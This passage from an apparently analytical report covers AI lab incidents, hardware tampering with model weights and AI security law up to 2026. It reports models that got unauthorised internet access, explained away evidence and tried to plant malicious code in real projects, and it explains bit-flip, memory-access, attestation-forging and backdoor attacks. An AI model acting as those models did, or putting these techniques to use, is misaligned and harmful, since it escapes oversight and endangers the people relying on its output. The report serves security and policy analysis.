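A release gate is a rule that a product can't go out until it meets certain conditions. It works best if the company sets the conditions before it announces a date, because afterward it will be strongly tempted to adjust them. The GPT-4o update passed its gate because none of the conditions covered flattery. Anthropic's freeze used a gate inside training, requiring a new certificate for each repaired environment before the company could use it again. A similar rule might have helped OpenAI in July if it had required someone to explain the earlier warnings before testing resumed.

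Companies can also move people from products to safety. In April 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The reassignment began months before the public incidents, but the company acknowledges that it did not cover evaluations, especially outside ones. The engineers were protecting Anthropic's own systems, while the open connection was at a supplier.

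In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. At that rate, work that took 100 days would take 120 on the same machines, and this permanent slowdown probably matters more than the two-week pause.

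The problem persisted after the pause. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. The second incident was smaller and OpenAI contained it, which suggests that some of the new controls worked. The length of a pause is a poor measure of its value. Anthropic's month-long freeze had clear conditions for each environment, while outsiders have only OpenAI's word that its repairs were ready when training resumed on 1 October.

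A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to its rivals, as the race model describes. Anthropic therefore supports a verifiable agreement for the whole industry to slow down together, but it has not slowed down on its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR's researchers were uncertain about the figure and disagreed among themselves. If it is roughly right, a month-long safety review now covers about twice as much new progress as it did in autumn 2025.

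### What outside reviewers may publish

Outsiders can check a company's judgement only if it lets them see the evidence and report what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften criticism.

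In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some model design details.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the missing evidence was important, but readers can't check most of its reasons.

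METR used this freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Reaching such a threshold can hold up a company's work, so a company in a hurry has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't reached it yet.

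### Haste, misalignment or unforeseen ability

Lahav argues that a wrong setting caused the incidents in Irregular's tests and that the models did not subvert any safeguards. He has a stake in this explanation, because a wrong setting is much easier to fix than a model that attacks real companies. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend).

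By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. When researchers replayed the PyPI incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This difference suggests that the open connection was not the only cause.

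The two explanations are easier to separate in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so no misconfiguration caused the attack. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model failed at its assigned task and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. It attacked just as often when the institute's experts stated explicitly that a real person was on the other side. This result is bleaker than Anthropic's, perhaps because the two tests presented the evidence differently.

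The unexpected abilities of AI agents partly explain what happened at OpenAI, where agents combined flaws that the company didn't know about. Those abilities explain less of what happened after late May, because by then staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. They explain even less at Anthropic, where Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic faults.

Haste can also contribute to misalignment. If a company trains a model on tasks it hasn't had time to check, it may teach the misbehaviour that its test environments later have to contain. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments shows that this can happen, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind its breach. But Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away the evidence, and the tendency did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic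 examined. More time for checking would probably have prevented several of these incidents, but Anthropic might still have had a model that attacked real targets when it had the chance.

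## Tampering through chips, memory and servers, 2024 to 2026

Signing a model's file doesn't protect the copy of the weights that the server loads into memory. The server may use that copy for weeks and doesn't normally check it again. Someone who alters the copy in memory changes the running model, even though the file on disk still matches its signature.

An operator could recompute the hash of the weights in memory every hour, but the program that does this runs on the same machine, which the attacker may control. The hash also doesn't cover the rest of the memory, which includes the code that the processor runs and, on many servers, stored results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) simulates changing a single bit of those stored results.

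### What one flipped bit does

A common 16-bit format stores a weight as one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For most positive numbers,

value = 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0. If the first exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30:

before: 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5
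after: 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

The weight is now 65,536 times too large, and it dominates any sum that includes it. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which nobody would notice. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers most weights in most models, so an attacker has many weights to choose from.

### GPUHammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program reads one row over and over, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and some of their bits flip. An attacker can therefore change a victim's data by accessing only the rows next to it. Researchers have studied this attack, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

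Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The University of Toronto researchers used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested. They then arranged for part of a victim's image-recognition model to be stored in one of those bits and made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour.

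In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, and the other four models also dropped below 0.2%. These figures come from two flips that hit the first exponent bit. Two other flips hit the fraction and lowered ResNet50's accuracy only to 80.24%.

The attack required the attacker and victim to share a GPU, and the victim to use memory-management software that quickly reuses memory another program has just freed. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a flipped one, had to be off. The researchers got no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, including the A100, a data-centre chip with a different kind of memory.

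A model with 0.02% accuracy is also easy to notice, so an attacker targeting safeguards would look for bits that weaken the model's refusals when flipped but leave its other behavior unchanged. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks* cites an attack called PrisonBreak that did this to language models through GPU memory, and *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted flips to agents. The attacker has to know which bits to flip, which is easier to work out for an open-weight model, and needs a memory cell that flips in the right place.

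### ECC and the attacks of 2026

NVIDIA recommended ECC, which stopped GPUHammer. On the A6000, ECC slows AI programs by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Both losses are small for a company that depends on its model's answers, but Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

GPUBreach flips bits in the page tables, the GPU's records of which memory belongs to which program. An ordinary program can then read and rewrite everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers changed a single instruction in a mathematical library that many models use, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. An hourly hash of the weights wouldn't have detected this, because the weights hadn't changed. The researchers also took control of the whole computer despite an active IOMMU, a component that limits which parts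 of the main memory a device can reach.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then got past ECC. NVIDIA's version protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it can mistake three for one and "repair" the wrong bit. Its safety therefore depends on flips being rare. If N flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

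N² ÷ 2W

The four memory sections tested on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. GPUHammer's eight flips would be expected to produce about 0.000001 double flips, meaning two flips in the same block. GPUThor's 57,244 flips would be expected to produce about 49, and GPUThor counted 53. The number of flips rose about 7,000-fold and the expected number of double flips about 50 million-fold, so a protection that looked complete in 2025 had failed a year later.

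| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on the A6000, with ECC off | ECC during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Took over the GPU's memory and the computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | Took over the computer |

With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable bits and then less than two minutes to take over the machine. One method used a triple flip that ECC had wrongly repaired. The other used double flips. ECC detects these, but the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds before it shuts down, which was long enough for the attack. This method worked only with the IOMMU off. An attacker seeking only disruption can crash the card about once an hour, although TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives one crash every two hours.

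GPUThor did not tamper with a model while ECC was on. But an attacker who controls the computer can edit the system prompt or switch off the classifier without having to find the right bit in a weight.

The four cards on which GPUThor worked are all from the same generation and use GDDR6 memory. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA stresses that the same patterns caused no bit flips on the other memory types tested, including one used in data-centre chips. The largest commercial models mostly run on such chips, so the attack mainly threatens universities and smaller companies that share workstation cards. That may change, since the researchers expect others to adapt the technique to newer cards.

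The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates NVIDIA's security notice to 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, warned that a driver update alone would not fully fix the problem and told operators to check that both ECC and the IOMMU were on. This is still good advice, because without ECC the GPUThor attack takes about a minute instead of four days. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A lasting fix needs memory that counts how often a program reads each row and refreshes neighbouring rows in time, which nobody can add to a card already in use.

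### Eclypsium's altered chatbot

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed how to change a model's answers without Rowhammer. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers altered the weights of a running model on an NVIDIA platform. The model then assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and the user could not see it.

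The attacker has to start on a network that reaches one of two helper computers inside the server: the data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run the data centre, or the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to manage the server remotely. From the DPU, an attacker can read and rewrite the server's memory without going through the main processor. Certain security settings must also be off. The report doesn't name them, but NVIDIA's reply suggests that they include limits on which memory a device may access.

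NVIDIA said it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, found them credible and said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The target is new. An intruder with this access could always have stolen data or crashed the server, and can now also leave the server running with an AI model that gives slightly worse advice.

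The demonstration is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's marketing, which describes its DPUs as a separate security layer that keeps working when the server is compromised and that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass. The separation helps when an intruder is on the server, but it hides an intruder on the DPU from the server's own security software.

Tampering with a coding model may be more useful to an attacker than making a chatbot give bad medical advice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could bias a model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency" or weakening the checks on security certificates. A customer who used the resulting code would build the flaw into their own product, where it would remain after the server restarted with clean weights.

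CNN's report includes no success rate and no test of whether the altered models still answered other questions normally. Eclypsium also has a commercial interest because it sells a product that checks NVIDIA GPU firmware, as Cybersecurity News notes.

### Laboratory attacks and real exposure

Researchers demonstrated all these attacks on machines they owned or rented. Before GPUThor, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer in real use. There is no publicly known case of a criminal or a state altering a model's weights in memory.

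That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a changed bit in memory leaves no altered file and disappears when the server restarts. An operator who saw strange answers would probably restart the server first, erasing the evidence. But attackers have also had easier options. The intruders in the LiteLLM and Amazon Q cases needed only a stolen credential, and a criminal who can get one has little reason to spend four days looking for weak memory cells. A state that wants to alter one customer's answers without leaving a trace has more reason to make that effort.

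Commercial servers have weaknesses that such an attacker could use. In a press release, the security company Binarly described two flaws in management controllers made by Supermicro, a large server manufacturer. The flaws let an attacker install malicious firmware that is hard to remove and can remain after the operator wipes the server for its next customer. Binarly was advertising a conference talk and reported no victims.

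Hasty deployment also leaves servers exposed. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, with an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet and no login. Outsiders could see what hardware each organisation ran and, on hundreds of servers, crash the tool, but they could not change a model this way. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda said that providers were adding GPUs faster than they could secure them. An operator who forgets to require a login may well also forget the memory protections that NVIDIA relies on.

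### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A customer who rents a cloud server, such as a hospital running a model that advises patients with chest pain, can't inspect the server's settings in person. Confidential computing protects a program from the rest of the machine it runs on, and remote attestation gives the customer evidence that the protection is on.

The hospital's software starts in isolated memory. The processor encrypts this memory or blocks access to it, so other programs, attached devices and the cloud company's administrators can't read or change it. NVIDIA's version reserves at least one whole GPU for the customer. It also needs a main processor with its own protected mode, such as those from Intel and AMD.

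As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. Measuring means computing a hash and folding it into a running total:

new total = hash(old total, hash of the next component)

The components include the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model. Altering any of them or reordering them changes the final total, and software that loads later can't restore the original total.

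The chip then signs a report of the total with a secret key. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that the manufacturer must vouch for each device's identity before shipping it, which lets the hospital tell a real chip from a program imitating one. The report also includes a random number that the hospital has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.

Finally, the hospital's key server checks the signature and compares the total with the one it approved. The hospital has stored its weights encrypted on the rented machine, and it sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the totals match. A server with altered firmware gets no key, so the weights remain unreadable. This last step matters most, because the report gives no protection unless someone acts on it.

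In principle, isolated memory blocks Eclypsium's route, because the DPU is one of the devices it shuts out. It should also prevent the original GPUHammer attack, since the attacker can't share the hospital's GPU. *GPUHammer* makes this second point but doesn't test it. Attestation alone would stop neither attack, because its report describes what the machine loaded at the start and doesn't change if a bit flips later.

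### The cost, and a $1,000 attack

Confidential computing slows AI chips only modestly. A 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's Hopper chips by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, several of them from Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical questions to a language model. That is about as much as ECC slows a chip. The slowdown was close to zero for longer texts and for larger models, which are the most valuable to protect. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU, and larger models spend a greater share of their time computing.

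The main weakness of trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate data in memory, is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's memory and its circuit board, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and recorded the encrypted data. Because the encryption always turned the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text, the researchers were able to work out secret keys by looking for repeats. One was a key that Intel machines use to prove that their security reports are genuine.

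Someone with that key can forge a report from a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used the attack to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, so that a customer could believe his model was running in protected mode when it wasn't. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA said physical controls could reduce the risk.

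That answer is adequate for most attackers, because a criminal on another continent can't open a server in a guarded building. But the data-centre operator can, and so can its technicians or a government that orders it to cooperate. Vendors sell confidential computing largely on the promise that customers needn't trust the operator, but TEE.fail shows that the hospital still has to trust the operator not to open the server.

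### What a matching report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that the approved software started on a genuine chip but, like a signature, it can't show that the approved model was safe. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials. If a company had approved that copy, every report would have matched the approved version, and isolated memory would have protected the backdoored weights from interference.

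A genuine chip can also contain a malicious circuit. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports on HAMLOCK, a laboratory attack by researchers in Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between a model and a chip. The attack changes at most three of the model's neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. The model on its own still classifies the image correctly, but a small circuit hidden in the chip detects the high values and forces the wrong answer.

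In the simplest version of HAMLOCK, the altered model misclassified every triggered image when it ran on the altered chip. On a normal chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, and two standard backdoor scanners found nothing. The attacker must be able to alter both the model and the chip's design or manufacture, which few people can do. But if the attacker alters the chip before the manufacturer vouches for it, the chip will still sign valid reports.

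Attestation also misses changes to any file the operator left out of the measurement, such as one that holds the system prompt or filter settings. If the operator measures everything, each driver update and edited prompt changes the expected total, and somebody has to approve the new one. *Trusted Security Governance for Secure AI Infrastructure* argues that confidential computing doesn't by itself govern such security-critical operations. If an update goes out at midnight and the key server doesn't release the key, the hospital's chatbot stays down until an engineer works out which component changed. He can restore the service much sooner by adding the new total to the approved list without checking what changed.

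## Standards and laws on AI integrity, 2023 to 2026

An engineer who approves an unchecked change to get a hospital's chatbot running again probably breaks no AI law. Governments have published advice about such changes since 2023, but most of it is voluntary. The main European rules won't apply before December 2027.

### Guidelines on tampering and security levels for theft

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, led work on international guidelines for building AI systems securely, which 19 partners endorsed. The guidelines warned that attackers may change models, data or prompts during or after training. They advised developers to compute and share hashes of model files and datasets as soon as training ends, and to keep a good version they can return to.

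The guidelines also covered technical debt, which comes from haste: engineering shortcuts that bring quick results but cause problems later. According to the guidelines, AI developers were likely to build up a lot of it because they work fast and have few settled practices. The guidelines advised tracking it from the start, but nobody checks whether developers follow any of this advice.

In 2024, the US research institute RAND published a more detailed report on protecting model weights from theft. The report sorts defences into security levels (SL) by the attacker they should withstand. Banerjee and Aarne summarise the top three levels.

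| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies, in standard operations | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, for several years | Nearly $1 billion |

RAND's levels give developers a definite target, which the 2023 guidelines lack. Many defences against theft, such as restricting access to storage, also hinder tampering. Limiting outgoing data hinders theft because a thief has to copy out a huge file. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, but the limit doesn't stop an intruder from changing one line of a system prompt. RAND also has no power to inspect companies, so a company that claims to meet a level is assessing itself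 unless it hires an outside assessor.

### A British code becomes a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific about changes. The code is voluntary, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share with others, keep their models and data under version control, and manage the risks of each new or altered setting. It only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration.

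That ranking looks wrong in hindsight. Such a log would have covered the edits to Grok's prompt and the flag that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters, and a hash of the weights would have revealed neither. The code is also slightly inconsistent, because another provision requires an audit trail for the "lifecycle management" of models, datasets and prompts, which a strict reader could take to include every edit.

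To address data poisoning, the code requires developers to document where public training data came from, on the grounds that they will probably discover any poisoning only after training. It recommends recording the web address and the date of collection. The code also requires a company that builds on someone else's model to rerun the safety evaluations before using it, which would catch some models that have lost their refusals through fine-tuning.

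In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, though people may support a voluntary code more readily than a binding one.

The government intended the code to become an international standard through ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published the material first as a technical specification and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) has the same 13 principles as the British code, with almost identical titles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline did not apply to AI developers, who can ignore the standard unless a law or a contract refers to it.

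ETSI has at least made compliance easier to check. A companion document explains how to assess a system against the standard, so a customer can demand an assessment before signing a contract. In January 2026, ETSI published a method for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that one-time audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026). This matters for prompts and filter settings, which an engineer can change soon after an audit.

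The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes a general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use. It includes limits on who may change a system's configuration and checks on the integrity of software. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting parts of the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for organisations that use generative models, run agents or develop models. A federal contract can make NIST's controls binding on a supplier, though NIST doesn't inspect AI companies.

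### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or identify people by their faces. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers of recruitment software. These developers often build on another company's general-purpose model, but under the Act they are responsible for the whole system's compliance, even if the model's maker won't supply the necessary technical information. They can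 protect their own settings, but they usually can't examine the model's training data or confirm which weights are on the maker's servers.

Article 15 does little to prevent hasty engineering, because a provider's own engineers are not unauthorised third parties. Other articles address it indirectly. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and keep records, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. General chatbots and coding assistants aren't normally high-risk, so Article 15 probably would not have applied to the Grok and Amazon Q incidents.

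According to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), a provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. For recruitment software, the provider does this assessment itself, though national authorities can investigate later. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Galisai (2026) describes how the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards, and suggests that general standards should define processes and evidence while each sector sets its own thresholds. Following ETSI's standard would give a provider the same presumption only if the European Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

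The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, so as of December 2026 no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

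Providers of general-purpose models already have duties under the EU's AI Act. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It doesn't define "adequate", but a code of practice, which companies may decline to sign, fills in the details. A recital, which guides courts but creates no duties, mentions the circumvention of safety measures as well as theft. The provider must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

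### American state laws and a White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

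Unlike Article 15, this provision covers insiders, but it protects only model weights. A developer could therefore comply fully and still let any engineer edit the system prompt or switch off a classifier.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are among the state laws that require frontier developers to publish or audit their safety practices. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

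The most prominent federal measure is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine records of who changed a safeguard and when, but a company can ignore the findings without breaking any law.

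### The case that integrity is neglected

Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering, unlike theft, has no framework that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance. They doubt that companies will develop one alone, because many of the necessary controls slow down their own staff. Their claim that no framework exists is a little too strong, since the British code and ETSI's standard do give some concrete guidance, but neither grades its defences by the strength of the attacker, as RAND does for theft. Their main example of a real attack, the supposed backdoor in DeepSeek R1, is poor evidence. They make four proposals to the US government.

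They would first have it organise trial attacks. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed weak defences in military networks. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by its third year for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, since a realistic test could ruin an expensive training run.

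They also want NIST to write voluntary standards that add integrity to RAND's top three levels. These would cover multi-person approval of changes, monitoring for disloyal insiders, and regular checks that the running weights match the approved ones. Users would get proof of which model and system prompt they were dealing with, which no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered.

Under the third proposal, the Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies warn each other about attacks. Companies would need legal protection to take part, because antitrust law may bar rivals from sharing details of attacks such as data poisoning. Finally, government research agencies would hire three programme managers to fund projects on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and getting useful work from models that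 nobody fully trusts.

The trial attacks are the most valuable of these ideas because they would show whether a defence works, while meeting a standard often shows only that a company has documented one. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results to avoid helping adversaries and share only anonymised lessons, so customers wouldn't learn which company had failed. The proposals are also aimed at deliberate attackers, and a team that attacks from outside may never notice that the company skipped half its own safety tests.

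### Voluntary standards or binding rules

One argument for voluntary standards is that nobody yet knows how to meet some of the demands of a strict law. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the kind of hidden-preference poisoning described in *Phantom Transfer*, and they think defences against the most capable states need years of research. If a law required such defences now, companies would have to stop training models or pretend to comply. Galisai says AI is hard to standardise at all, because a system's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluation methods are immature and systems change after approval. A standards body can also revise a 16-page document more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

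Cost is another objection. Suppose compliance requires two specialists and a yearly outside assessment, together costing $600,000. That is 0.12% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 20% for one with $3 million. California addresses this through its revenue threshold, and Banerjee and Aarne would likewise limit their measures to the most advanced systems. These limits are sensible, but they can exclude suppliers such as LiteLLM, whose code many other products depend on.

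Punzi and colleagues make the case for binding rules. They argue that voluntary principles leave so much to each organisation that protection becomes uneven, at the expense of the people the systems affect. Competition strengthens this argument. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a team that cuts its safety level from 0.9 to 0.75 while its fully hostile rival stays at 0.9 raises its expected payoff by about 0.029. A voluntary promise gives it no reason to forgo that gain, but a penalty might. The cut stops paying when

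chance of getting caught × penalty > 0.029

If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of 0.058 is enough. If they catch one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 0.58, which is more than the team's whole expected payoff. So a binding rule that nobody enforces may achieve little more than a voluntary one. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above its threshold, so a single fine is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of an earlier launch, though bad publicity might.

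Companies may comply with both kinds of rule only on paper. A company can write an excellent procedure for reviewing prompt changes and never enforce it, as may have happened at xAI. If the company also assesses itself, nobody may notice. California's law also gives companies a reason to keep their published frameworks vague, because they can be fined for breaking the promises in them.

An assessor can check a system without relying on its paperwork by attempting an unapproved change on a copy of the live system and seeing whether it succeeds. This would take an afternoon and requires no new science. Legislators could reasonably require a few such measures, including approval by a second person and change logs, which even a small supplier could afford to keep. They could leave the unsolved problems to voluntary standards.

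### Which rules reach corner-cutting

Rules against unauthorised changes mostly don't cover developers who weaken safeguards in haste. Incident reports could reveal these cases, depending on what counts as an incident. In California, an unauthorised modification of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. That provision would not have covered Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters, because the problem involved a setting rather than the weights and caused no known injury.

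*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a broader scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and skipped checks usually show up first in near misses. A duty to report hazards would have covered the missing filters. It would also produce many more reports, so regulators would need enough staff to read them.

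A useful report also has to explain the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs of an agent's actions, documents about the system and details of the tools the agent used, and give investigators access on request. Voluntary databases usually lack such material because companies consider it sensitive. A draft of the EU's code of practice called for "root cause analysis" but didn't explain how to do it.

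Their own scheme sorts the causes within a system into training data, training methods, system prompts and the surrounding code. It has no separate category for deadlines or staffing, so it needs an addition to deal with haste. The aviation scheme they cite includes the organisation's influence and poor supervision. An AI report could cover these too by recording which checks the company skipped, who decided to skip them and when the product was due.

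Outside auditors can find a skipped check before it does harm if they are allowed to compare the test dates with the release date. The British code recommends independent security testers but does not require them. METR's staff now have something close to this access at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it.

Employees are often the first to know about shortcuts, as when OpenAI's staff anonymously told newspapers about rushed tests. California's law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A tester who thinks that one week was too short might struggle to show a catastrophic danger or a violation, unless the company's framework had promised more time. Staff at outside testing firms may not qualify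 for protection, even though a supplier built the environments in which Claude reached the internet. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

Criminal law is poorly suited to engineers who override safeguards in honest haste, and it is unclear how far it covers even deliberate sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne note that nobody has tested in court whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who uses authorized access to subvert a model.

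Civil liability is more promising, because it doesn't depend on legislators foreseeing each shortcut. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving the maker was negligent. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. Liability comes too late to prevent the first injury, and it helps less if the maker kept no records, so the change log that the British code recommends but doesn't require could decide a case.
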